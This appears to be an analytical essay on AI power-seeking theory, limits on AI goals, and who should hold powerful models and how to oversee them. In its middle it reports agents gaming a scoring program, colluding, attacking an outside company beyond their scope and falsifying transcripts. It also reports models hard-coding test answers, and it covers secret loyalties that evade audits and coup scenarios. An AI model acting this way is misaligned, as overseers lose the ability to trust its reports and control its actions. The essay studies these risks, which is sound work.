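R(s) is the reward for state s, V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

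The video game Pac-Man illustrates the counting argument behind the theorem. Suppose that going left means immediate death from a ghost, while going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and survival in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice leads to a set of lasting outcomes that contains a copy of everything the other choice offers, then shuffling any reward function produces at least as many versions that favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single dead end, so most reward functions favour avoiding it, at least for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run.

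The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent acts optimally, the world is finite, and one set of options contains a copy of another. "Most" means most of the shuffled versions, each counted equally, whereas designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that rewards without the bad incentive may be hard to specify. They do not prove that an agent that gains power, as they define it, takes power away from anyone else.

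*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the assumption of optimal behaviour is unnecessary. It replaces that assumption with "retargetability", which means roughly that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. If every setting that leads to outcome A has n rearranged versions that lead to B instead, with no overlap between them, then the settings that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A by at least n to one. For example, a player in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge can open with any of five moves. If the player picks the move with the highest reward, the settings that favour one of the other four moves outnumber those that favour "down" by four to one.

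Retargetability matters for restriction because it is close to what customers pay for. A general-purpose agent is valuable because people can point it at many different tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will make systems easier to retarget. But their result is weaker than its title suggests. A program that picks among the three Pac-Man outcomes at random also satisfies the theorem, since it survives two times in three, but nobody would say that it seeks power, because a count of outcomes is not evidence of planning. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI will soon threaten human survival. The theorems alone cannot establish that likelihood, but they do give a reason to expect that gaining options will probably help a capable planner whose goal nobody chose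 carefully.

### Designing the limits in

Armstrong and Levinstein try to limit effort by penalising a system's effect on the world. They define its score as

U = u − μR,

where u is the payoff for the task, R measures the system's impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The payoff u has an upper limit that the system can nearly reach without much difficulty, while the penalty is meant to grow without limit. The ten-item planner with a charge for machines is a simple case of the same formula.

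The hard part is measuring impact, since every action changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI was switched on, X, with the world in which a chance fault kept it off, ¬X. They describe each possible world w by a list V_w of perhaps billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their measures is the largest change in the probability of any such list:

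R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

An AI that took over the world would change a great many of these facts. But if an AI served a voter apricots instead of biscuits and this happened to swing a close election, it should incur almost no penalty, because nobody could have predicted the effect.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, a difference between probabilities cannot exceed 1, so this version of R has a maximum, and the penalty deters drastic action only if μ is large compared with the maximum value of u. Second, with billions of facts on the list, any exact combination is very improbable, so an AI could change the future a great deal without much changing the probability of any single combination. Another of their measures handles this second problem better. It takes a large set of possible human values and checks whether knowing that the AI was on would change the expected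 outcome as judged by any of them. Even so, a sufficiently powerful AI could set the listed facts however it chose, so the penalty has to work before the AI gains that much control.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) instead proposes a system limited in time and domain. The system runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its answers and gives it rewards. It tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining reward is zero. Influence over the outside world would come too late to increase the system's reward, so it has no reason to seek any.

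This works only if the system has the right beliefs. It might suspect that its reward is a number in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after leaving the room, and that would give it a reason to manipulate the operator. Cohen and colleagues make the system favour explanations of the world that need little memory during an episode, reasoning that it takes more memory to track the outside world as well as the room. They assume that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous explanation needs more memory than the true one. On that assumption, they prove that a system with a strong enough preference for low-memory explanations will very probably settle on harmless ones and stay with them. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor.

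Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable" because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. "Asymptotically" in their title also means that the guarantee covers only the long run, not the early episodes. Even a practical version would suit only some customers, because an agent in a sealed room could answer questions about how to treat a disease but couldn't run a company's servers. The system is also rewarded for persuading its operator, so the operator might carry out a convincing wrong answer.

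A later proposal, Bounded AI, focuses on a system's abilities rather than its goals. It aims for systems strong enough to deliver much of the benefit of advanced AI but too weak in other skills to cause a catastrophe that people could not interrupt. Designers would establish how far each system's effects could reach and whether operators could stop them in time, both inside and outside its intended domain. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, already fits the description. The proposal rules out areas where the possible damage is great and understanding is poor, such as fully automated research on AI safety.

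This approach depends on separating useful abilities from dangerous ones. In early 2025 there was some reason to think this was possible, because models that answered doctoral-level questions could still fail at noughts and crosses. Mythos Preview is evidence against it, at least for software, because its skill at exploits came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Bounded AI looks most practical for narrow scientific tools and least practical for general coding agents, which have far more customers.

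### Whether trained models plan like this

The planners in these arguments have a definite score and choose whatever raises it. Developers build language models differently, by training a network to predict text and then using rewards to strengthen some of its behaviour. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by Turner, argues that a network trained with the usual methods need not end up pursuing reward, because the reward shapes its habits without becoming its goal. Turner has since criticised his first theorem paper for encouraging the opposite impression.

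A trained model may also have tendencies that don't add up to an overall plan. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a tendency to close every bracket in code. Jemal Young's *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals* (2026) suggests three ways a model could acquire an open-ended goal, which would be more dangerous. Developers might train it on open-ended tasks, they might reward it with points that accumulate without end, or training might by chance produce an open-ended internal goal that does well on limited tasks. Young thinks the third is very unlikely. When someone objected that being helpful has no natural stopping point, Young answered that today's models are trained to be helpful and "stop just fine".

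*Superintelligence 12* quotes a broader objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that people who expect clever machines to seek domination are projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto them. The objection works against stories about machines that crave power, but not against the ten-item planner, which takes another machine because doing so raises its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999.

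The best reply to the other doubts is that a system has to keep returning to its target after each setback to finish a long task. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", whatever is happening inside the machine. Customers pay for that persistence, so developers will keep training for it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes one form it already takes, in which current models routinely do unintended things to score well, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. It calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent" but says it increasingly resembles the pursuit of good scores. Today's models probably don't consistently maximise anything, but a model that persistently tries to pass a test can still take actions that go far beyond the test.

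### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of cyber exercises. Each agent had one exercise to pass and was supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Many joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

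The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had exercises that the designers had unintentionally made impossible to pass by legitimate means.

Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without solving the exercises. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, so they spent days trying to deceive or alter the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. As far as METR knows, the program made no such check. METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had at first reported that they wanted to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On METR's account, the agents behaved like the ten-paperclip agent, which already has its paperclips and goes to great lengths to remove a remaining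 doubt.

Each agent could gain only by passing one exercise, but this did not keep its actions small. The limit on the agents' domain failed when they found each other and then reached an outside company. Activity dropped on 12 July, after many of the runs had ended, so a time limit may have done more to restrain the agents than anything in the goal itself.

The agents in this incident were trying to get a pass, which is a bounded objective, and METR does not report that they sought power for its own sake. They were a small fraction of all the agents launched, and one of the models involved was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The scale of the activity is well documented, but the agents' exact motives remain uncertain because METR's evidence is limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of about 1,300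 very long transcripts. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries that the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale.

METR also found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, which testing one agent at a time would have missed. Some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments.

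### Testing with open-ended goals

A test for unbounded planning would keep the model the same and change the limits on its goal. Testers could put the model in charge of a simulated business that can buy machines, borrow money and hire other agents. In one set of runs, it would have to make ten items and pay for every resource. In another, it would make ten items with free resources, and in a third, it would make as many as possible. The testers would then repeatedly increase the time and budget tenfold and record how much the model acquired, whether it stopped on its own, and whether it stopped when told to.

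A planner like the one in the worked example would use few resources while it had to pay for them, and more and more once they were free. A model that treats "ten items" as the end of the job would behave much the same either way. Varying the price would also show roughly how low it must fall before a model starts to expand. If a model expands only when resources are almost free, a modest charge may be an adequate safeguard. The third set of runs is harder to interpret, because a model that makes as much as possible is doing what it was told. In those runs, the testers would look at what the model does to people and property in its way.

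Published experiments cover parts of this. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gave eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tasks with three to five blocks, running each model 30 times on every task and subtask. The researchers compared the results with benchmarks from 10,000 simulated runs per setting. They also tried models that reason at length before acting, but these often made up the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal representations. It alters the environment in controlled ways and sets tasks with several goals, some of which matter only as steps to others. Experiments like these measure how consistently a model pursues an assigned goal. Testing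 whether a model would expand its pursuit of a goal would also require goals with no end and budgets that grow.

Even a much better test would fall short, because nobody can safely give a system an unbounded objective in the real economy to see what it does. A simulated economy leaves out any opportunities its designers didn't think of. A model may also detect the simulation and behave differently. Readers of *Superintelligence 12* suggested nesting simulations so that a system could never tell whether it had reached the real world. Others replied that a system with an accurate enough model of real physics could tell the difference.

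Testers would have to extrapolate from small budgets to large ones, and behaviour may change abruptly in between. Suppose buying a supplier costs 1,000 units and makes every later expansion cheap. With budgets of 10, 100 and 900 units, the system can't afford the supplier and looks modest. With 1,000 units, it buys the supplier and starts to grow rapidly. A curve fitted to the first three results wouldn't predict this growth, and more runs at those budgets would only make the testers more confident in the curve. Testers can reduce this danger by looking for such thresholds in advance, for instance by giving the system the supplier at the start and watching what it does next.

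A developer that cannot rule out expansion can still record which limits were in force whenever the model behaved well, such as a spending cap, a deadline, isolation from other agents or human approval of each purchase. Anyone who holds the weights can remove all of these limits, but a customer who uses the model through the developer's service can't remove the ones the developer enforces. Evidence of good behaviour under limits therefore supports giving people access through the service much more than giving them the weights.

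## Choosing the holders and holding them to account

Even if a model behaves well under limits, someone must set and maintain those limits. Developers and governments can choose among six basic arrangements, which differ most in who could stop a holder that behaved badly.

| Arrangement | Who holds the system | Who could stop a bad holder |
|---|---|---|
| One developer picks its customers | That company | Its board, the courts and the government |
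| Several developers compete | Each company | The same bodies, and rivals with similar systems |
| A national government takes control | An agency, or a company under its orders | The legislature, the courts and voters |
| A group of states shares control | A joint body, or each member with its own copy | The other members |
| The developer publishes the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nobody could stop them all |
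| No one has the system | Nobody | Whoever enforces the ban |

### The case for each arrangement

A single developer is the simplest choice of holder. The company that trained the model knows it best, can cut off a customer at once and has only one set of weights to guard. Anthropic took this approach when it picked the partners for Mythos Preview. But the company has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the customers it decides to trust.

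Competition makes a holder's claims easier to check. OpenAI had a model similar to Mythos Preview, so critics could compare the two and question how exceptional Mythos Preview was. A customer unfairly refused by one company can try another, and no company can dictate terms to everyone. But the companies also push each other to move faster, and thieves have more places to steal from.

The argument for government control begins with AI's possible use in war. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might suddenly provide a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". Few people would want a company's executives to decide whether to launch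 one. A democratic government answers to voters, and it has counter-intelligence services that no company can match. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a centralized project keep the team that estimates risks separate from the people who manage those risks, and that it have written plans for emergencies, including theft of the model's weights and "internal power grabs".

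If several states share control, each can watch the others, and none has to fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage alone. But it is hard to get them to agree and to verify that they comply. Publishing a model's weights spreads power most widely, because no gatekeeper can cut anyone off, but nobody can reverse the release.

A ban is the only arrangement that does not depend on finding trustworthy people. It makes most sense for a system that might escape even a well-meaning holder's control. But a ban denies everyone the system's benefits, including defenders who would have used it to repair software, and its enforcers need considerable power of their own.

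The right arrangement depends on what the model can do. Several companies can reasonably hold a model that finds software flaws, since its users can also patch those flaws. A model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus should have far fewer holders, and perhaps none.

### Yudkowsky's criteria for an adequate project

In November 2017, at another researcher's request, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky listed six qualities that a good AGI project would need. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the list in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Yudkowsky grades each quality from "token" upwards. His main concern is alignment, or getting a system to behave as people intend. The table gives his standard for "adequate" and adds evidence that an outsider could look for, which his list does not cover.

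| Quality | Yudkowsky's "adequate" level | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | Voting rights, contracts, and who overruled whom in past disputes |
| Research closure | Everyone accepts secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know | Access logs and publication rules |
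| Operational security | A major government could not steal the system unnoticed without an unusual effort | Staff screening, and trial break-ins by hired experts |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put avoiding harm to humanity before their own bright ideas | Binding promises, and what the leaders did when one became expensive |
| Alignment mindset | A technical lead with deep security thinking can insist on whatever safety requires | Whether the lead has ever stopped a launch |
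| Resources | A two-year lead over everyone else | Benchmarks, chip counts and rivals' results |

Trustworthy command is the hardest of these to check. At the token level, a project only keeps control away from people who reject the idea of aligning AI. A better project has a contract that gives control of the system to the group that understands the danger, rather than to the board. In an adequate project, the board also understands the danger, and would not object if the technical leaders kept a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish the system. At the "excellent" level, no authority could undo the safety measures. Yudkowsky had no idea how to move towards that level without making matters worse.

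An outsider can learn much of this from documents, including who appoints the board, who can order a release and who can dismiss the head of safety. Documents do not show whether directors understand the danger, though the directors' past decisions give some indication. In the disk-erasing arrangement, Yudkowsky names nobody to check the team, which could destroy the system in defiance of a sensible board as well as a reckless one. An outsider should ask who could stop each powerful person in a project and whether anyone ever has.

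The criteria also conflict with one another. Secrecy and tight security hide the evidence that an outsider needs to judge the command. Yudkowsky rates military-grade security as excellent but doubts that a project could get it without depending on a body that lacks trustworthy command. He adds that when two projects merge, the result is only as closed as the leakier one, which is a serious problem for a group of states.

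Some of these standards rest on Yudkowsky's expectation that a leak of the code would by itself destroy the world. A leak of Mythos Preview would not have done that, so a holder of such a model could manage with weaker security and a shorter lead. Command matters under any arrangement with few holders, because so much depends on each of them. In 2017 Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI wrote that they knew of no project that met all the conditions. Judging by the evidence from 2026, no project has the two-year lead, since even Mythos Preview was only months ahead in cyber skills.

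### The case against restriction

Restricting a model can also fail by driving people elsewhere. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction without a supervised alternative may move risk around without reducing it. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance in large clusters. Most other countries cannot train a strong model, so downloading one is among their few ways to have AI that no foreign company can switch off. Gomes expects the loss of that option to lead to more unapproved use, more dependence on foreign cloud services and a shift to suppliers outside Western rules. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

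Gomes also argues that restriction doesn't address the main technical weakness, which is that a little further training can remove a model's safeguards. Researchers did this to an open-weight model and to a closed one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten harmful examples were enough, and the training cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service.

This comparison favours restriction more than Gomes allows, because OpenAI could monitor or withdraw its training service. His evidence that people get round restrictions is stronger, although it mostly concerns chips and office software, and smuggling a chip does not give anyone the weights of Mythos Preview. He would publish weights widely and build safeguards into the chips that run them, under an international body, but he accepts that older chips without them are a problem. Until the safeguards are common, the most useful part of his case is the condition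 that a holder that withholds weights should offer excluded countries supervised access at a price they can afford.

In *Locked Down*, an essay on American AI policy, Leicht worries that control will gradually drift to officials and a few laboratories. Officials first ask informally for a say in releases. Developers agree, partly because their own products alarm them and partly because they fear something worse. The government then turns the practice into rules, an intelligence agency sees each model first, and officials discover that they can delay a release without forbidding it. Existing laws would let a president go much further and turn a company into something close to a government body. Each step responds to a real danger. Leicht counts the export order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 among the harshest measures. Officials often retreat from such measures,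 but they usually keep part of the new control.

Leicht thinks governments can restrict AI more tightly than they could the printing press, because AI depends on large data centres and scarce chips, and whoever has the best systems can use them to monitor everyone else's. Secrecy then makes the drift towards restriction hard to reverse, because once the important facts are classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to act.

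He accepts much of the security case and expects the lockdown to happen, so he focuses on dividing the power it creates. He proposes that civilian agencies stay involved, Congress legislate soon, whistleblowers get better protection, and outside evaluators build expertise that the government lacks. His account of how the drift happens is more convincing than his claim that it is inevitable, since he also reports that many officials would rather not have the job. An expiry date on each new restriction would help, because keeping the restriction would then require a new decision.

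### How the number of holders changes the risk

Every additional holder is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance per year of misusing the system or losing control of it, independently of the others. The formula for repeated attempts then gives the chance that at least one of n holders fails in a year:

1 − 0.99^n.

| Holders | Chance of a failure in one year | Chance of a failure in ten years |
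|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.3% |

Five holders run the same risk over ten years as fifty holders run in one year, because both add up to fifty years of holding the system. Even a small group of holders therefore becomes dangerous if the arrangement lasts long enough. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true one.

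Real holders also do not fail independently. If all fifty use the same security software, a single flaw could expose them all. In the extreme case where they always fail together, the yearly chance of a failure drops back to 1 per cent, but each failure involves all fifty holders.

The formula leaves out how holders affect each other. A company with rivals has reasons to behave well, because customers can leave and competitors can expose it. If losing its rivals raised a company's yearly chance of failure from 1 to 5 per cent, it would be slightly more dangerous as the sole holder than five holders at 1 per cent each.

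The number of holders may also affect how much damage misuse does. Suppose that each holder has a 1% chance of misusing its system in a given year, and that misuse does 1 unit of damage when other holders with similar systems can contain it and 10 units when nobody can. Five holders would then cause an expected 5 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.05 units a year, and a sole holder would cause 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. But if the other holders cannot contain the misuse, five holders would cause 0.5 units, five times as much as one. In that case a spy or an ambitious insider would need to capture only one holder to do the full damage, however well the others behaved. The choice between few holders and many therefore depends largely on whether the rest could contain one that misused its system.

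The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* predicts that AI will make some weapons cheap to build and nearly impossible to defend against. For example, an attacker could release two pandemics at once for far less than a country would have to spend to prepare for both. Mutual deterrence breaks down as the number of armed parties grows, and the cost of training a given AI system keeps falling. The author therefore sees no good alternative to a monopoly on such AI, probably held by the American and Chinese governments, which would let everyone else use the safe functions. Ordinary people might still live well, because AI would make comfort so cheap that a few rulers with slight goodwill could provide it for everyone.

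A reader replied that people also have an urge to dominate others, and that in many people this urge is stronger than altruism. The reader argued that the powerful exploited the masses until firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that ordinary people gained political rights because they had become dangerous. The author had used North Korea to show how a weak party with terrible weapons can protect itself from a strong one. The reader pointed out that North Koreans have no such protection from their own government.

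The reply is a good argument against relying on goodwill. But it is a poor reason to let dangerous weapons spread, because it assumes that a handful of people could at most harm the strongest states. If that assumption is wrong, the world needs to keep the number of holders small, and everyone else needs a way to constrain them without weapons.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines the worst form of misuse by a holder, which is seizing power. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and coups have failed when enough of them refused to take part. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a coup would no longer need their consent, and one person or a very small group could stage one even in an established democracy. The paper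 identifies several ways this could happen and safeguards that developers and governments could adopt.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | A head of state or military chief replaces people with AI systems that obey that leader alone | Rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, and limits on how governments may use them |
| Secret loyalty | The head of an AI project builds systems that pass security tests and later act on that person's behalf | Audits for hidden loyalties, and military AI from several independent suppliers |
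| Exclusive access | A few insiders alone have superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking | Sharing the best systems with several independent bodies, and more outside oversight of the project |

Secret loyalties would be especially hard to remove once AI systems do most AI research, because a disloyal system could build the same loyalty into its successors. Audits would also be less reliable because models often distinguish tests from real use.

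Restricting a system to a few holders deliberately gives them exclusive access. The proposed remedy is to share the system, which seems to conflict with keeping the number of holders small. A holder can avoid most of that conflict by letting others use the system without giving them the weights. Investigators working for a legislature, a court or a rival agency could then use the same functions as the holder's own staff, without adding copies. But the holder could still cut them off or secretly give them a weaker model, so they would need a legal right to access and a way to verify which model they were using.

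A holder can also apply its ordinary safeguards to its own leaders. A company that logs and reviews customers' requests to a model can do the same with its chief executive's requests, and it can require a second person to approve any change to the model's instructions or training. Both measures impose little burden while the leaders are trustworthy, and colleagues would see if a leader tried to remove them.

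These scenarios assume AI that could replace soldiers and officials almost completely, which the systems of 2026 cannot do. The people behind such a coup would also be in danger, because they would have to trust their AI systems with great power and have few humans to supervise them. That would make it easier for a misaligned system to take control itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most ambitious check now in use is the embedded evaluator, an outside specialist who works inside a company and can see much of what its employees see. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues for this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but a model can do harm inside the company long before then. Testing the finished model also can't reveal some important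 facts, such as whether the company monitors every internal use. Apollo notes that late testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

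OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The scopes differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

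OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not meet the pledge. Apollo Research did secure one term worth copying, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether a finding of no problems came from a thorough search or a narrow one.

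*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and it acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of those companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, and a bank cannot shut out its regulator.

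The objection about authority is correct, and it applies equally to the four assessors at OpenAI. The objection about independence is weaker, because METR has published findings critical of its hosts. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated AI research. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report. An evaluator with no legal power can therefore correct a holder's reasoning but cannot make the holder stop.

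Another doubt concerns who pays the evaluator. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment but accepted free use of the models. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture, which also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. A common fund that every developer had to pay into would remove the evaluator's fear of losing a client.

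### When secrecy removes the evidence

Overseers need evidence, and the best evidence about a powerful system is often what its holder most wants to keep secret. This caused little trouble in early 2026, when METR studied the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions.

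In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the team would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

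That reason is a serious one, because details of how a company speeds up its research would help rivals do the same, and restriction is partly meant to prevent that. But the same details show how close the company is to a large lead, which is what the public most needs to know about a holder. A company could also use this reason to hide something merely embarrassing, and readers would have no way to tell.

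METR's agreement partly remedies this by allowing it to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and say whether its findings depend on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusion rests on hidden evidence but cannot check the conclusion themselves. This matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

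Anthropic's August risk report shows why somebody outside the company should read the full version. In the public text, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company was less sure in the private text. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said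 in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Showing the evidence to more people under a duty of secrecy would preserve most of the confidentiality. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and related material. A legislature could assign staff with security clearances to review each redaction, so that the company would no longer decide alone what counts as sensitive. Every additional reader may leak the evidence, but leaking a few dozen pages about the pace of research would be much less dangerous than leaking the model weights.

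### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

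The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

The public evidence does not show which account is right, and the two are partly compatible. A researcher could break a rule about sensitive information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know, and then the rule would be part of the problem. The protocols that OpenAI published five weeks later include sections on employees' discussions with assessors and on resolving disputes. Such rules protect an employee only if they state in advance what staff may tell an evaluator, and if someone outside the employee's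 chain of command decides unclear cases.

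## Giving customers the useful functions without the dangerous ones

Most customers want an AI model for ordinary work and don't need its dangerous functions. A holder that keeps the weights can therefore offer tiered access, selling one model in several forms with different functions depending on who the users are and what they need. By May 2025, Anthropic was letting some customers, each vetted by hand, use its models without the usual safety classifiers. A year later it built two products on the same idea.

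### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Fable's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

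A developer can also offer the same model with other combinations of safeguards. Anthropic planned a version for selected biologists that removed the biology safeguards but kept the cyber safeguards. Fable 5 at first sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so other biologists had to wait. Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens sent to either product and $50 for every million returned, which was less than half of what Mythos Preview had cost.

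Anthropic has kept the arrangement since. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was on general sale while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest pair, again one model in two forms, and prices the restricted form at $8 and $40. It also gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for an ordinary customer. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The effect varies widely between customers. A web developer loses almost nothing, but a professional penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems to find their weaknesses, loses the main reason to buy the model.

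### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to partners it picked itself, through Project Glasswing. The project launched in April 2026 with 12 partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

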